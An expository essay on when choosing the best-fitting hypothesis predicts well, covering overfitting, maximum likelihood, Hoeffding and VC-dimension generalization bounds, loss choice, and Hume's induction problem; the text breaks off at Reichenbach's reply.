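# Choosing Models by Their Fit to Past Data: The Case for It and When It Misleads

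## Fit to past data and accuracy on new data

Choosing by fit means preferring the hypothesis that agrees most closely with the data already in hand. An economist does this when drawing a regression line through past prices, and so does a doctor who picks the diagnosis that best matches a patient's symptoms. Most machine-learning methods do it too. In statistics the practice goes back to the eighteenth century, and its best-known forms are least squares and maximum likelihood. Philosophers of science discuss it in debates over confirmation, simplicity and the aims of science.

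However, people usually want a hypothesis to predict new cases, and a good fit to old cases does not guarantee that it will. Statisticians, learning theorists and philosophers have tried to work out when good fit is a reason to expect good predictions. Their answers use a small set of terms.

### Hypotheses, loss and two kinds of error

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), a textbook of learning theory, begins with a newcomer to a Pacific island who has never eaten a papaya. The newcomer tastes a few, notes the colour and softness of each, and wants a rule for predicting which papayas on the market stall are tasty. A *hypothesis* is one fully specified rule, which gives a prediction, "tasty" or "not tasty", for every combination of colour and softness. A hypothesis that someone puts to use is a *model*. A *family* of hypotheses, or hypothesis class, is the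 set from which the newcomer chooses. For example, it might contain every rule that marks off a rectangle on a chart of colour against softness and labels the papayas inside it tasty. Similarly, y = 2 + 3x is a hypothesis and "all straight lines" is a family. Many statisticians and philosophers use "model" for the whole family, which causes much confusion.

A *loss* is a number that measures how bad a prediction was. For yes-or-no predictions, the simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. For quantities, such as a baby's birth weight predicted from ultrasound measurements, the usual loss is the squared error, the square of the difference between prediction and outcome. Under squared error, one miss of 10 units counts as much as a hundred misses of 1 unit, so anyone who wants to weigh large and small misses differently should choose another loss.

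Write ℓ(h, z) for the loss of hypothesis h on case z, and let z₁ to zₘ be the m past cases used to choose a hypothesis. The *training error* of h is its average loss on those cases:

Train(h) = (1/m) × (ℓ(h, z₁) + ℓ(h, z₂) + … + ℓ(h, zₘ))

"Good fit" means low training error and nothing more. The *true error* of h is its expected loss on a new case z from the source D, the probability distribution that generates the cases to be predicted:

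True(h) = E ℓ(h, z), where z comes from D

The symbol E stands for the average over all the cases D can produce, each weighted by its probability. With the 0-or-1 loss, the true error is the probability of a wrong answer. Even the best possible hypothesis seldom has a true error of zero, since two papayas of the same colour and softness may taste different.

Anyone who has the data can calculate the training error, but calculating the true error requires knowing D, and the newcomer does not know how papayas vary across the island. The natural course is to use the training error in place of the true error and choose the hypothesis in the family with the lowest training error. This is the *best-fit rule*, which learning theorists call empirical risk minimization. It assumes, among other things, that past and future cases come from the same source.

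Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give an extreme case in which choosing by fit to past data fails. Suppose that papayas are spread evenly over a chart of colour and softness, and that exactly half of the chart's area is tasty. Consider a hypothesis that repeats the recorded verdict for any papaya whose colour and softness exactly match one already tasted, and answers "not tasty" for all others. Its training error is 0, so no hypothesis fits better. But a new papaya has no chance of exactly matching an old one, so in practice the hypothesis answers "not tasty" for every new papaya. Half of them are tasty, so its true error is 1/2, no better than a coin toss.

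### Likelihood and least squares

When a hypothesis yields probabilities instead of single answers, the usual measure of its fit is the *likelihood*, the probability it gives to the observed data. If a coin lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses, the hypothesis that heads has probability 0.5 gives that result a probability of about 0.12, and the hypothesis that heads has probability 0.7 gives it about 0.27. The second hypothesis has the higher likelihood, but that does not make it more probable. Someone who had just received the coin from a bank would still think it fair. The University of Michigan's 2024 course note *Least squares as maximum Gaussian likelihood* emphasises that likelihood is a function of the hypothesis with the data held fixed. For measurements on a continuous scale, any exact value has probability zero, so statisticians use the probability density instead.

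The method of maximum likelihood picks the hypothesis in the family with the highest likelihood. For the coin, that is a heads probability of 0.7, the observed share of heads. The method is a case of the best-fit rule because, when the loss on each observation is the negative logarithm of its probability under the hypothesis, the hypothesis with the highest likelihood has the lowest training error.

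Least squares, the method of choosing the hypothesis with the smallest sum of squared errors, turns out to be a case of maximum likelihood. Assume that each observation yᵢ equals the prediction h(xᵢ) plus an independent error, and that the errors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and a fixed standard deviation σ. The likelihood of h is then a product of Gaussian densities, and its logarithm is

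log L(h) = Σᵢ log( (1 / (σ√(2π))) × exp(−(yᵢ − h(xᵢ))² / 2σ²) )

= −m log(σ√(2π)) − (1 / 2σ²) × Σᵢ (yᵢ − h(xᵢ))²

The first term in the second line is the same for every h, so the likelihood is highest where the sum of squared errors is lowest. This result depends on the assumed noise distribution. If large errors are more common than that distribution implies, maximum likelihood leads to a different loss.

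According to *The Epic Story of Maximum Likelihood* (Stigler, 2007), Daniel Bernoulli in 1778 multiplied together the densities of separate observations and looked for the value that made the product largest, but neither he nor his contemporaries gave a reasoned defence of doing so. In 1809 Carl Friedrich Gauss derived least squares from Gaussian errors. He also assumed that all values of the unknown quantities were equally probable beforehand, so he could claim to have found the most probable values. Nineteenth-century textbooks often kept the method but dropped the assumption of equal probability. In 1916 Ronald Fisher sent a defence of the method to the editor Karl Pearson, who replied that it lacked a clear rationale. Fisher answered in 1922 by arguing that maximum likelihood gives the most precise estimates available in large samples, though he admitted to doubts about the rigour of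 his proofs.

Pearson's complaint was fair, because the hypothesis with the highest likelihood can still predict terribly. An event with a true probability of 1 in 1,000 has about a 74 percent chance of never occurring in 300 independent trials. If it never occurs, maximum likelihood sets its probability to zero. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that in examples of this kind the true error under the logarithmic loss is infinite, because the hypothesis assigns zero probability to an event that will eventually happen.

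### Best fit, best prediction and truth

It is easy to confuse three questions: which hypothesis fits the past data best, which will predict new data best, and which is true. The first can be answered by calculation. Philosophers express the comparison through the law of likelihood, by which an observation favours one hypothesis over another exactly when it is more probable under the first. Sober (2023) defends the law in *Realism, Empiricism, Instrumentalism* and stresses that it only compares hypotheses with each other. A false hypothesis can therefore be favoured over every rival considered if nobody has thought of the true one.

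The relation between the second question and the third is more disputed. The philosopher Ernest Nagel suggested that seeking truth and seeking accurate predictions are the same goal, because true theories predict best. Sober (2002), in *Instrumentalism, Parsimony, and the Akaike Framework*, agrees about single hypotheses but not about families of hypotheses. If someone knew every detail of the true hypothesis, no other would predict better on average. But scientists typically know at most that the truth lies somewhere in a family, and they have to use the data to pick a member. The member they pick from a family that contains the truth may predict worse than one they pick from a family that does not.

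Sober gives the example of two vast fields of corn. A researcher measures 100 plants from each and finds average heights of 69 and 65 inches. One family of hypotheses contains only the hypothesis that the fields have the same average height. The other allows any difference, and its best-fitting member is a difference of 4 inches, which matches the samples perfectly. Two fields that large surely do not have exactly equal averages, so the first family is false and the second contains the truth. Sober nevertheless holds that the first family may predict new samples better.

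How seriously to take that "may" depends on the numbers. Let δ be the real difference between the fields, σ the standard deviation of heights within each field, and n the number of plants sampled per field. A prediction of no difference is off by δ. A prediction copied from the samples is off by an amount whose square averages 2σ²/n, because the sample averages vary by chance. The false family therefore predicts better on average when

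δ² < 2σ² / n

If σ is 8 inches, a figure chosen for illustration, then with 100 plants per field, ignoring the real difference is the better policy only if that difference is below about 1.1 inches. An observed gap of 4 inches would be rare if the real difference were that small, so the researcher in Sober's example should probably trust the gap. With only 4 plants per field, the threshold rises to about 5.7 inches, and ignoring a real difference of several inches would be the better policy.

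The same thing happens in ordinary regression. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, considers an outcome that depends on two measured variables plus noise, and shows that a model fitted without one of them can have lower expected error on new cases than the correct model, fitted with both. This tends to happen when the noise is large, when the omitted variable has a small effect or varies little, when the two variables are highly correlated, or when the sample is small. In those conditions, the data contain so little information about the omitted variable's effect that estimating it adds more error than leaving the variable out.

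Someone who wants to know what causes what and someone who wants a forecast may have good reason to choose different models from the same data. Navigators, for example, used Ptolemaic astronomy, which puts the earth at the centre of the heavens, long after astronomers had abandoned it as false. Researchers do not always distinguish these aims. Shmueli reports a search of 1,072 papers published between 1990 and 2006 in the two leading journals of information systems, the study of how organisations use computing. Of these, 52 were empirical papers that made claims about prediction, and only seven of those built or tested their predictions properly.

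### A worked example with five points

Let the truth be y = x, and suppose that measurement adds a Gaussian error with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Someone who does not know this observes y at five values of x:

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| observed y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

Each observation differs from the true value by 0.5, alternately above and below it. Real errors would be less regular, but this pattern keeps the arithmetic simple.

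The first family consists of straight lines. The average of x is 2 and the average of y is 2.1. The least-squares slope is the sum of (x − 2) × (y − 2.1), which is 10, divided by the sum of (x − 2)², which is also 10, so the slope is 1. The line must pass through the point of averages, so its equation is y = 0.1 + x. It misses the observations by 0.4, −0.6, 0.4, −0.6 and 0.4. The squares of these errors sum to 1.2, and their mean, the training error, is 0.24.

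Now take the family of fourth-degree polynomials. It includes every straight line, so its best member cannot fit worse than the best line. A fourth-degree polynomial has five adjustable coefficients, enough to pass through any five points with different values of x, and here the exact solution is

y = 1/2 − (13/3)x + (20/3)x² − (8/3)x³ + (1/3)x⁴

Its training error is zero. The best-fit rule, applied to this larger family, selects it.

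The true error depends on how new cases arise. Assume that each new x is equally likely to be any of the same five values, with a new measurement error each time. Every hypothesis has an average squared error of 0.25 from the noise alone, plus the square of its distance from the truth. The line is 0.1 away from the truth everywhere, which adds 0.01. The polynomial reproduced the old measurement errors, so it is 0.5 away from the truth at each of the five values, which adds 0.25.

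| Hypothesis | Training error | True error | Prediction at x = 0.5 | Prediction at x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, y = x | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Least-squares line | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.6 | 5.1 |
| Fourth-degree polynomial | 0 | 0.50 | −0.31 | 20.5 |

Ranking the hypotheses by training error reverses their ranking by true error. Even the least-squares line fits the data slightly better than the true hypothesis does, because its intercept has shifted to suit the errors in this sample. Ranking them by likelihood gives the same order as training error. With σ at 0.5, the five observations are about twelve times as probable under the polynomial as under the true hypothesis.

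The polynomial does even worse away from the observed values. At x = 0.5, between two observations that are both 0.5, it dips to about −0.31. At x = 5, one step beyond the data, it predicts 20.5, but the true value is 5. Statisticians call it *overfitting* when a model matches accidents of the sample and, as a result, predicts worse than another available hypothesis.

The five points alone do not show that the line is the better choice. If the polynomial had been true, an observer could have recorded the same five values, and the line's prediction at x = 5 would have been off by more than 15. The example shows that a hypothesis can fit past data well and still predict new data badly, and that someone who knows only the fit cannot tell when this has happened.

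## The statistical argument for choosing the best-fitting hypothesis

In the example of the five points, the polynomial that matched the data exactly had about twice the true error of the straight line. But the best-fit rule often works well, and probability theory explains why. The explanation starts with a single hypothesis that has not been fitted to the data, then extends to whole families of hypotheses. The result is weaker for a family, by an amount that depends on how many different hypotheses the search could have ended on.

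### One hypothesis, chosen in advance

Suppose the newcomer arrives with a rule learned elsewhere, such as "soft papayas are tasty", and tastes m papayas to see how well it does. Under the *same-source assumption*, the papayas in this sample and those still to be eaten are independent draws from one unchanging probability distribution. Statisticians call such draws i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". The rule's training error is then an average of m independent numbers, each with the true error as its expected value. By the law of large numbers, this average approaches the true error as m grows.

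Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains this by symmetry. The newcomer chose the rule without looking at the sample, so the papayas in the sample are no different from any others with respect to the rule. Any future papaya could just as well have been in the sample.

The law of large numbers does not show how close a sample of a given size will come. For that, learning theorists use Hoeffding's inequality. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, then for any margin ε

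P( |Train(h) − True(h)| > ε ) ≤ 2 × exp(−2mε²)

where P is the probability over all the samples that the newcomer might have drawn. Let d be the chance of failure that the newcomer is willing to accept. Setting the right-hand side equal to d and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2/d) / (2m) )

With 1,000 papayas and d = 0.05, the margin is 0.043. Before tasting anything, the newcomer has at least a 95 percent chance that the rule's error on the sample will be within that margin of its true error. Halving the margin takes four times as many papayas. If losses range from a to b, the margin is b − a times as large. If losses have no upper limit, as with squared errors in general, the inequality does not apply without further assumptions.

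### Why a search breaks the guarantee

Now suppose the newcomer picks a rule by its fit. A thousand islanders each offer a worthless rule, which is right about any papaya with probability 1/2, and the newcomer tries all of them on the same ten papayas. A given rule gets all ten right with probability 1/1,024, but the chance that at least one of the thousand does is about 62 percent. If the newcomer adopts such a rule, its training error is 0 and its true error is 1/2. Hoeffding's inequality held for each rule taken singly, but the search picked out a rule for which the sample was misleading.

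The symmetry no longer holds, as Seldin points out, because a different set of papayas might have led to a different choice. In his more extreme example, a university has 2n students, and someone wants to predict from a student's identity number whether the student was born on an even or an odd day of the month. The family of hypotheses contains every possible assignment of "even" and "odd" to the 2n numbers. Given the birthdays of n students, the best-fit rule always finds a hypothesis with zero training error. But the sample covers at most half of the students, and the predictions for the rest are only guesses, so the hypothesis's true error is at least 1/4 on average.

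It is easy to mistakenly apply the single-hypothesis margin to a fitted hypothesis. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) includes that margin in its simulations of fitted classifiers, but only as a diagnostic for comparison, with a warning that it is not automatically valid when the same sample is used for both fitting and evaluation.

### A guarantee for the whole family

The remedy is to require that every hypothesis in the family have a training error close to its true error, a property learning theorists call *uniform convergence*. Whichever hypothesis is chosen, its training error is then close to its true error.

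For a family of N hypotheses, the derivation takes two steps. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the sample misleads by more than ε about any one hypothesis is at most 2 × exp(−2mε²). And the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, a fact known as the union bound. The chance that the sample misleads about at least one of the N hypotheses is therefore at most

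N × 2 × exp(−2mε²)

Setting this equal to d and solving for ε as before gives the margin for the whole family:

ε = √( ln(2N/d) / (2m) )

The union bound holds even if the hypotheses are dependent or nearly identical. The margins below are for d = 0.05.

| Hypotheses in the family | m = 100 | m = 1,000 | m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.136 | 0.043 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 0.230 | 0.073 | 0.023 |
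| 1,000,000 | 0.296 | 0.094 | 0.030 |

The margin grows very slowly with N, because N enters only through its logarithm. Searching a million hypotheses instead of one roughly doubles the margin. But the family in Seldin's birthday example has 2²ⁿ members, and the logarithm of that number grows in proportion to the sample size. The margin therefore stays above 0.8 however many students there are, which is too large to be useful.

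The case for the best-fit rule now follows in three lines. Let h be the hypothesis with the lowest training error in the family and h* the one with the lowest true error. Nobody knows which hypothesis h* is. If every training error is within ε of the corresponding true error, then

True(h) ≤ Train(h) + ε

Train(h) ≤ Train(h*), because h has the best fit

Train(h*) ≤ True(h*) + ε

and so True(h) ≤ True(h*) + 2ε. The best-fitting hypothesis is at most two margins worse than the best hypothesis in the family. One margin allows for the possibility that h looks better than it is, and the other for the possibility that h* looks worse than it is. With 1,000 hypotheses and 1,000 cases, the loss from choosing by fit is at most 0.146, with a probability of at least 95 percent. Getting it down to 0.05 would take about 8,500 cases, or about 14,000 for a million hypotheses.

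Part of this is because the proof is looser than it needs to be. Course notes from the University of British Columbia point out, in effect, that the proof needs only N + 1 conditions to hold. None of the N hypotheses may look much better than it is, and h* may not look much worse than it is. This lowers 0.146 to 0.141.

The bound improves more when the fit is perfect. A hypothesis with a true error above ε has a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than exp(−εm), of getting m independent cases right. By the union bound, the chance that any such hypothesis in a family of N has a perfect record is below N × exp(−εm). For a million hypotheses and 1,000 cases, there is at least a 95 percent chance that no hypothesis with a true error above 0.017 fits perfectly. So a perfect fit in a family of limited size is strong evidence of a low true error if there are enough cases. Ten papayas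 were far too few for the thousand islanders.

### Infinite families and the VC dimension

Most families that people use are infinite. The newcomer's family of rectangles on the chart of colour against softness is infinite because each edge can lie anywhere. If N is infinite, the formula above gives an infinite margin. But the union bound counts two nearly identical rectangles as two separate chances of being misled, even though a sample that misleads about one will almost always mislead about the other.

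In work published in 1971, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a better way to count hypotheses. For yes-or-no predictions, a sample can distinguish two hypotheses only if they give different answers on some case in it. Two rectangles that contain the same papayas have the same training error, so the choice between them does not depend on how the sample turned out. The relevant number is therefore how many different patterns of answers the family can produce on the sample. For example, a rule of the form "tasty if softer than a" can label m papayas of different softness in only m + 1 ways, although a can take infinitely many values. Without any restriction on the rules, there would be 2ᵐ ways.

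One obstacle remains, because the true error depends on all possible papayas and not just those in the sample. The proof gets round it with an imaginary second sample of the same size, which Seldin calls a ghost sample. If a hypothesis has a true error much higher than its training error, then it will probably also do much worse on the ghost sample than on the real one. The comparison now involves only 2m papayas, on which the family can produce finitely many patterns, and the union bound applies again. If G(2m) is the largest number of patterns that the family can produce on 2m cases, then with probability at least 1 − d no hypothesis has a true error that exceeds its training error by more than

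√( 8 × ln(2 × G(2m) / d) / m )

Whether this margin shrinks depends on how fast G grows. A family *shatters* a set of points if it can label them in every possible way. The *VC dimension* of a family is the size of the largest set it shatters. It measures the family's *capacity*, the range of patterns it can fit.

The VC dimension of the rectangles is 4. Four points arranged like the corners of a diamond can receive any labels, because some rectangle contains exactly the points to be labeled "tasty". No set of five points allows this. Any rectangle that contains a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest point of the five contains all five, so no rectangle can label those points "tasty" and a remaining point "not tasty".

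If a family has VC dimension V and m is larger than V + 1, the number of patterns on m points is at most (em/V)ⱽ, where e is about 2.718. This bound grows like a power of m, so its logarithm grows far more slowly than m. On 1,000 papayas, the rectangles can produce at most about 2 × 10¹¹ of the roughly 10³⁰¹ conceivable patterns.

The guarantee is still not useful in small samples. For the rectangles with d = 0.05, the formula gives a margin of 0.51 with 1,000 papayas, 0.18 with 10,000 and 0.06 with 100,000. A margin of 0.51 is useless for yes-or-no predictions. The margins are this large because the guarantee must hold for every possible source of papayas, including the most awkward. The philosopher Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, lists this pessimism among possible reservations about the theory and mentions early experiments in which much smaller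 samples were enough.

What the theory settles is which families have a guarantee at all. By the *fundamental theorem of statistical learning*, the following are equivalent for yes-or-no predictions with the 0-or-1 loss:

- The family has a finite VC dimension.
- Uniform convergence holds for the family, whatever the source.
- The best-fit rule comes as close as one likes to the best hypothesis in the family, given enough data, with a sample size that does not depend on the source.
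- Some method or other does so.

The argument already given proves one half of the theorem. For the other half, suppose the VC dimension is infinite. Then for any sample size m, the family shatters some set of 2m points. Suppose the source produces only those points. A sample of m cases covers at most half of them, and every possible labelling of the rest matches some hypothesis in the family, as in the birthday example. So for every method there is a labelling on which its expected error is at least 1/4, even though some hypothesis in the family makes no errors.

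The last item on the list means that, in these problems, if the best-fit rule fails on a family, no other method can succeed on it, where success means a guarantee for every source. In some other kinds of prediction problem, the best-fit rule fails and another rule works.

### Unlimited capacity from one adjustable number

A family's VC dimension can be very different from its number of adjustable parameters, which people often use to judge how flexible the family is. The two numbers agree for rectangles and several other common families. The standard counterexample is the family of rules that output "yes" when sin(ax) is positive and "no" when it is negative, which has one parameter, a, but an infinite VC dimension.

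An exercise sheet from the Czech Technical University (2025) shows how to construct a for the points x = 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, with any choice of labels. The value of a is π times a total that starts at 1 and increases by 10 if the first point is labeled "no", by 100 if the second is, by 1,000 if the third is, and so on.

For the labels "yes, no, yes" the total is 1 + 100 = 101, so a = 101π. At the three points, ax is 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π. The sine is positive at the first and third points and negative at the second, as required.

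Multiplying the total by one of the points shifts the decimal point so that the digit for that point lands in the units place. When a number with a fractional part is multiplied by π, the sine of the result is positive if the number's whole part is even and negative if it is odd. Digits further left add multiples of ten, which are even, and the 1 added at the start ensures that there is always a fractional part. MLweb's *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension* gives the proof for any number of points.

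Harman, Kulkarni and Narayanan prove a related result for quantities. Given some values of x between 0 and 1, a curve y = sin(ωx) can pass as close as one likes to any chosen values of y between −1 and 1 exactly when the x values are linearly independent over the rationals. This means that no combination of them with fractions as coefficients adds up to zero, unless all the coefficients are zero. The values 0.1 and 0.2 fail this condition, and a sine curve of this form that is zero at 0.1 must also be zero at 0.2. But x values picked at random from a continuous range almost always meet it. A scientist could therefore fit such a curve almost perfectly to random points by adjusting only ω, and the fit would be no evidence for the curve.

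| Family of yes-or-no rules | Parameters | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Points below a threshold on a line | 1 | 1 |
| Points inside an interval on a line | 2 | 2 |
| Points on one side of a straight line in a plane | 3 | 3 |
| Points inside an upright rectangle in a plane | 4 | 4 |
| Points on a line where sin(ax) is positive | 1 | infinite |

### The likelihood version

A similar argument supports maximum likelihood. Let p be the true probability distribution and q a hypothesis that assigns probabilities. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* from p to q is the expected difference between their log-probabilities:

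KL(p, q) = E( log p(z) − log q(z) ), where z comes from p

The divergence is zero if q is the same as p, and positive otherwise. If a coin is fair and q gives heads a probability of 0.7, the divergence is about 0.087, so each toss adds an average of about 0.087 to the true hypothesis's lead in log-likelihood. After 100 tosses the expected lead is 8.7, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 6,000.

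Rearranging the definition gives

E log q(z) = E log p(z) − KL(p, q)

The first term on the right is the same for every q, so the hypothesis with the highest expected log-likelihood is the one with the smallest divergence from the truth. *Non-asymptotic bounds for quasi-MLE, misspecified models, and dependence under group sequential sampling* (2026) relies on this equivalence. By the law of large numbers, the average log-likelihood of each hypothesis in the data approaches its expected value. Under suitable conditions this convergence is uniform over the family, and then the maximum-likelihood hypothesis approaches the member of the family closest to the truth.

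The result holds even when the family does not contain the truth. According to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017), Huber proved the first fundamental theorem on this case in 1967. Akaike pointed out the connection with the Kullback-Leibler divergence five years later, and White developed the theory in the early 1980s. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) calls the member of the family closest to the truth "pseudo-true" and emphasises that the method estimates this member when the family is wrong.

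The closest member of a model family may still be a poor description. Suppose half of a shop's customers spend close to 10 pounds and the other half close to 90, and an analyst fits a Gaussian distribution. The closest Gaussian has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of about 40. Its peak is at an amount that hardly anyone spends, and it gives negative spending a probability of about 11 percent. This does no harm if the analyst only wants the average, but it is a serious mistake if the shop wants to know what to stock. Collecting more data will only make the estimates of 50 and 40 more precise.

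### The four premises

The argument for the best-fit rule rests on four premises:

- Past and future cases come from the same source.
- The search was limited, so that the family has a small capacity relative to the sample.
- The family contains something good, that is, a hypothesis with a low true error.
- The loss matches the purpose of the predictions.

The same-source assumption requires that the cases be independent and that the source stay the same. Hoeffding's proof uses independence, and without it a large sample may contain very little information. If the newcomer tastes one papaya and writes down the verdict 1,000 times, the formula gives a margin of 0.043 for a single observation. Some dependence is harmless, since Hoeffding also showed that the bound holds for sampling without replacement, such as taking papayas one by one from a crate to learn about the whole crate. When the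 source changes, a model may do much worse, as in Seldin's example of a model fitted to articles from The Wall Street Journal and then used on tweets.

A limited search is harder to verify than it looks, because it includes every hypothesis the analyst might have chosen if the data had been different. In a 2025 sequel with the same main title, Sterkenburg imagines someone who looks at the data, writes down a hypothesis that fits them perfectly, and treats it as a family of one. If this were allowed, the fourth-degree polynomial in the five-point example would have the smallest possible margin. But the guarantee covers only families that the analyst specified before sampling. Similarly, if an analyst tries ten families and reports the best result, the relevant family is all ten combined. Even structural risk minimization, which allows a search over families of growing capacity in return for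 a penalty, requires the analyst to fix the families and their order beforehand.

The premise that the family contains something good carries much of the weight. The true error of the chosen hypothesis is the sum of two parts:

True(h) = True(h*) + ( True(h) − True(h*) )

The guarantee limits only the second part, the error that comes from choosing with a finite sample. The first part, the error of the best hypothesis in the family, can be any size. If the tasty papayas form a ring on the chart with the bad ones in the middle, the best rectangle may do little better than a guess, and the best-fit rule will find a rectangle of about that quality. Shrinking the family reduces the second part and usually increases the first. If the family has only one hypothesis, the second part is zero, but the data can't affect the choice.

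Uniform convergence lets us detect a bad family. Suppose the lowest training error in a family of 1,000 hypotheses is 0.40 on 1,000 cases. If every hypothesis's training error is within 0.073 of its true error, no hypothesis in the family has a true error below about 0.33, and the newcomer should look for another family. This check is impossible with the sine family, because some member may fit the sample almost perfectly whatever the truth is.

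### The loss has to match the purpose

The guarantee holds for any bounded loss, so it is not evidence that the chosen loss was the right one. Suppose that an insurer has paid four claims of £1,000 and one of £96,000, and wants to predict the next claim with a single constant. The best constant under squared error is the mean, £20,000. Under absolute error, it is the median, £1,000.

| Constant | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
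|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,805 | 19 |
| 20 | 1,444 | 30.4 |

The median has the lowest absolute error because raising the constant above 1 brings it closer to one claim and further from four. Under squared error, the single miss of 95 outweighs all the other errors.

Each answer is right for a different purpose. For setting a premium, 20 is right, because five premiums of 20 cover the total of 100, while five premiums of 1 would leave the insurer 95 short. Someone who wants to know what a typical claim looks like should prefer 1, which is exactly right for four claims out of five, whereas 20 is not close to any of them. If one claim in five is always 96 and the others are 1, the two answers will differ in a sample of any size.

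The 0-or-1 loss can mislead in the same way. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 patients have a disease. A rule that calls everybody healthy makes 10 mistakes, an error of 0.01. A rule that flags 50 patients, including all 10 who are ill, makes 40 mistakes, an error of 0.04. Choosing by fit selects the first rule. But if a false alarm counts as 1 and a missed case as 100, the first rule has a total loss of 1,000 and the second a total loss of 40. Of the four premises, the choice of loss is the one most within the analyst's control, because it requires only deciding what the predictions are for, not knowledge of the source.

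### Before and after seeing the data

Even when all four premises hold, it is easy to read too much into the result. The 95 percent in the guarantee is a probability over the samples that someone might draw. The true error of a given hypothesis is a fixed number that does not vary with the sample. Seldin reminds his readers of this because writers customarily state such results as upper limits on the true error, as if the true error were the uncertain quantity. Sterkenburg concludes that the guarantee that training error will probably be close to true error does not imply that a hypothesis with low training error on the observed data probably has low true error.

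A coin from a bank shows the difference. Take the hypothesis that every toss will land heads, and suppose that 560 of 1,000 tosses do. The training error is 0.44, and the margin of 0.043 gives a range from about 0.40 to 0.48. But if only one bank coin in a million is biased, this coin is still almost certainly fair, which would make the true error 1/2. The data are about 1,400 times as probable if heads has probability 0.56 as if the coin is fair, which is not nearly enough to overcome odds of a million to one. The guarantee still holds because it allows for an occasional misleading sample, and anyone who knows how rare biased bank coins are can tell that this sample is almost certainly misleading.

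Drawing a conclusion about the chosen hypothesis from the guarantee therefore takes another step, and Sterkenburg mentions two that statisticians have proposed. Following Fisher, one can say that either the training error is close to the true error or something exceptional has happened, and that it is reasonable to rule out the exceptional. Following Jerzy Neyman, one can adopt the policy of always acting as if the two errors were close, and accept being wrong in a small fraction of cases over the long run. Fisher's step fails for the bank coin, because there the exceptional explanation is the more probable one. Neyman's argument is sound, but it justifies only the policy, and someone with a single important decision to make may want more. In most applications nobody has background knowledge as strong as a million to one, and in those cases it seems reasonable to me to read both steps as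 treating the guarantee as rough evidence about the chosen hypothesis.

### Sterkenburg's means-ends defence

The guarantee compares the chosen hypothesis only with others in its family, and no theorem shows which family to use. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos made this a central objection to learning-theoretic arguments for simplicity. By the no-free-lunch theorems, every family will perform poorly on some data sources.

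Sterkenburg accepts this but argues that the guarantee is still worth having. He distinguishes an absolute justification, which would show that a method works whatever the world is like, from a model-relative one, which shows that a method makes good use of the assumptions its user brings to it. The best-fit rule has the second kind but cannot have the first. Sterkenburg places this view in a philosophical tradition that includes Charles Sanders Peirce, in which inquiry starts from beliefs that nobody seriously doubts at the time and the task is to improve them.

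His defence of simplicity is then a means-ends argument. Someone may want a method that will probably come close to the best hypothesis in the family, whatever source the data come from. By the fundamental theorem, this is possible only if the family has a finite VC dimension, and a smaller dimension gives a stronger guarantee for a given sample size. A person with that goal therefore has a reason to express prior knowledge as a family of low capacity, as far as that knowledge allows. The argument does not assume that the world is simple. It also gives no reason to prefer simple individual hypotheses, since a family of three very complicated curves has a low capacity too.

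Some philosophers reject prediction as the goal. Kevin Kelly objects that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler theories, ought to help scientists find the true theory, whereas these results concern passive prediction. He adds that acting on a prediction can change the source of the data. Sterkenburg agrees that these are fair concerns about the theory's scope. These concerns don't undermine the argument for those who want to predict data from a stable source.

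A more practical worry is that few people choose families the way the argument recommends. In deep learning, which fits networks with very many parameters, practitioners mostly find their families by trial and error and trust the results on held-out data. Sterkenburg replies that even they must restrict the search somehow, and do better when the restriction suits the problem. That is true, but weaker than the claim about VC dimension. When a family's capacity far exceeds the sample size, the margins in this argument are too wide to explain good predictions, so any explanation has to come from something other than the size of the family.

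## The argument from past success without assumptions about the future

The statistical case for the best-fit rule depends on the same-source assumption. People usually defend that assumption by arguing that rules fitted to past data have worked before, so they will probably work again. In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume argued that this defence is circular. Some of his successors have tried to show that trusting a good record is reasonable even for someone who assumes nothing about the future.

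### Hume's circularity objection

*Induction* is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, as when someone who has often eaten bread expects the next loaf to be nourishing. Hume accepted that people make such inferences but asked what reasoning supports them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains the two kinds of argument he considered. A demonstrative argument relies on logic alone, but there is no contradiction in supposing that the course of nature will change. A probable argument relies on experience, but every argument from experience assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which is what it would need to show.

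Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, uses an example from Wesley Salmon to show how weak the circular argument is. A counter-inductivist always expects observed patterns to reverse. After a thousand sunrises, this person expects the sun not to rise tomorrow, and has been wrong every day so far. But by the counter-inductivist's own reasoning, a method that has always failed is about to succeed. Inductivists and counter-inductivists can each defend their method by using it, so neither defence gives an outsider a reason to choose between them.

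Probability theory does not remove the difficulty, because it requires starting probabilities that it does not supply. Suppose someone considers every possible sequence of heads and tails equally probable beforehand. After 20 heads in a row, the sequences that continue with heads and those that continue with tails are still equally probable, so this person gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss, and would do so after any other record. Most other starting probabilities allow people to learn from experience, but calling those the right ones means assuming something about the world.

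### Reichenbach's reply

In the 1930s the philosopher Hans Reichenbach accepted that nobody can show induction to be reliable, but tried to show that it is still the best policy available. He compared it to an operation that may or may not save a patient. If the doctor knows that nothing else will save the patient, it is reasonable to operate.

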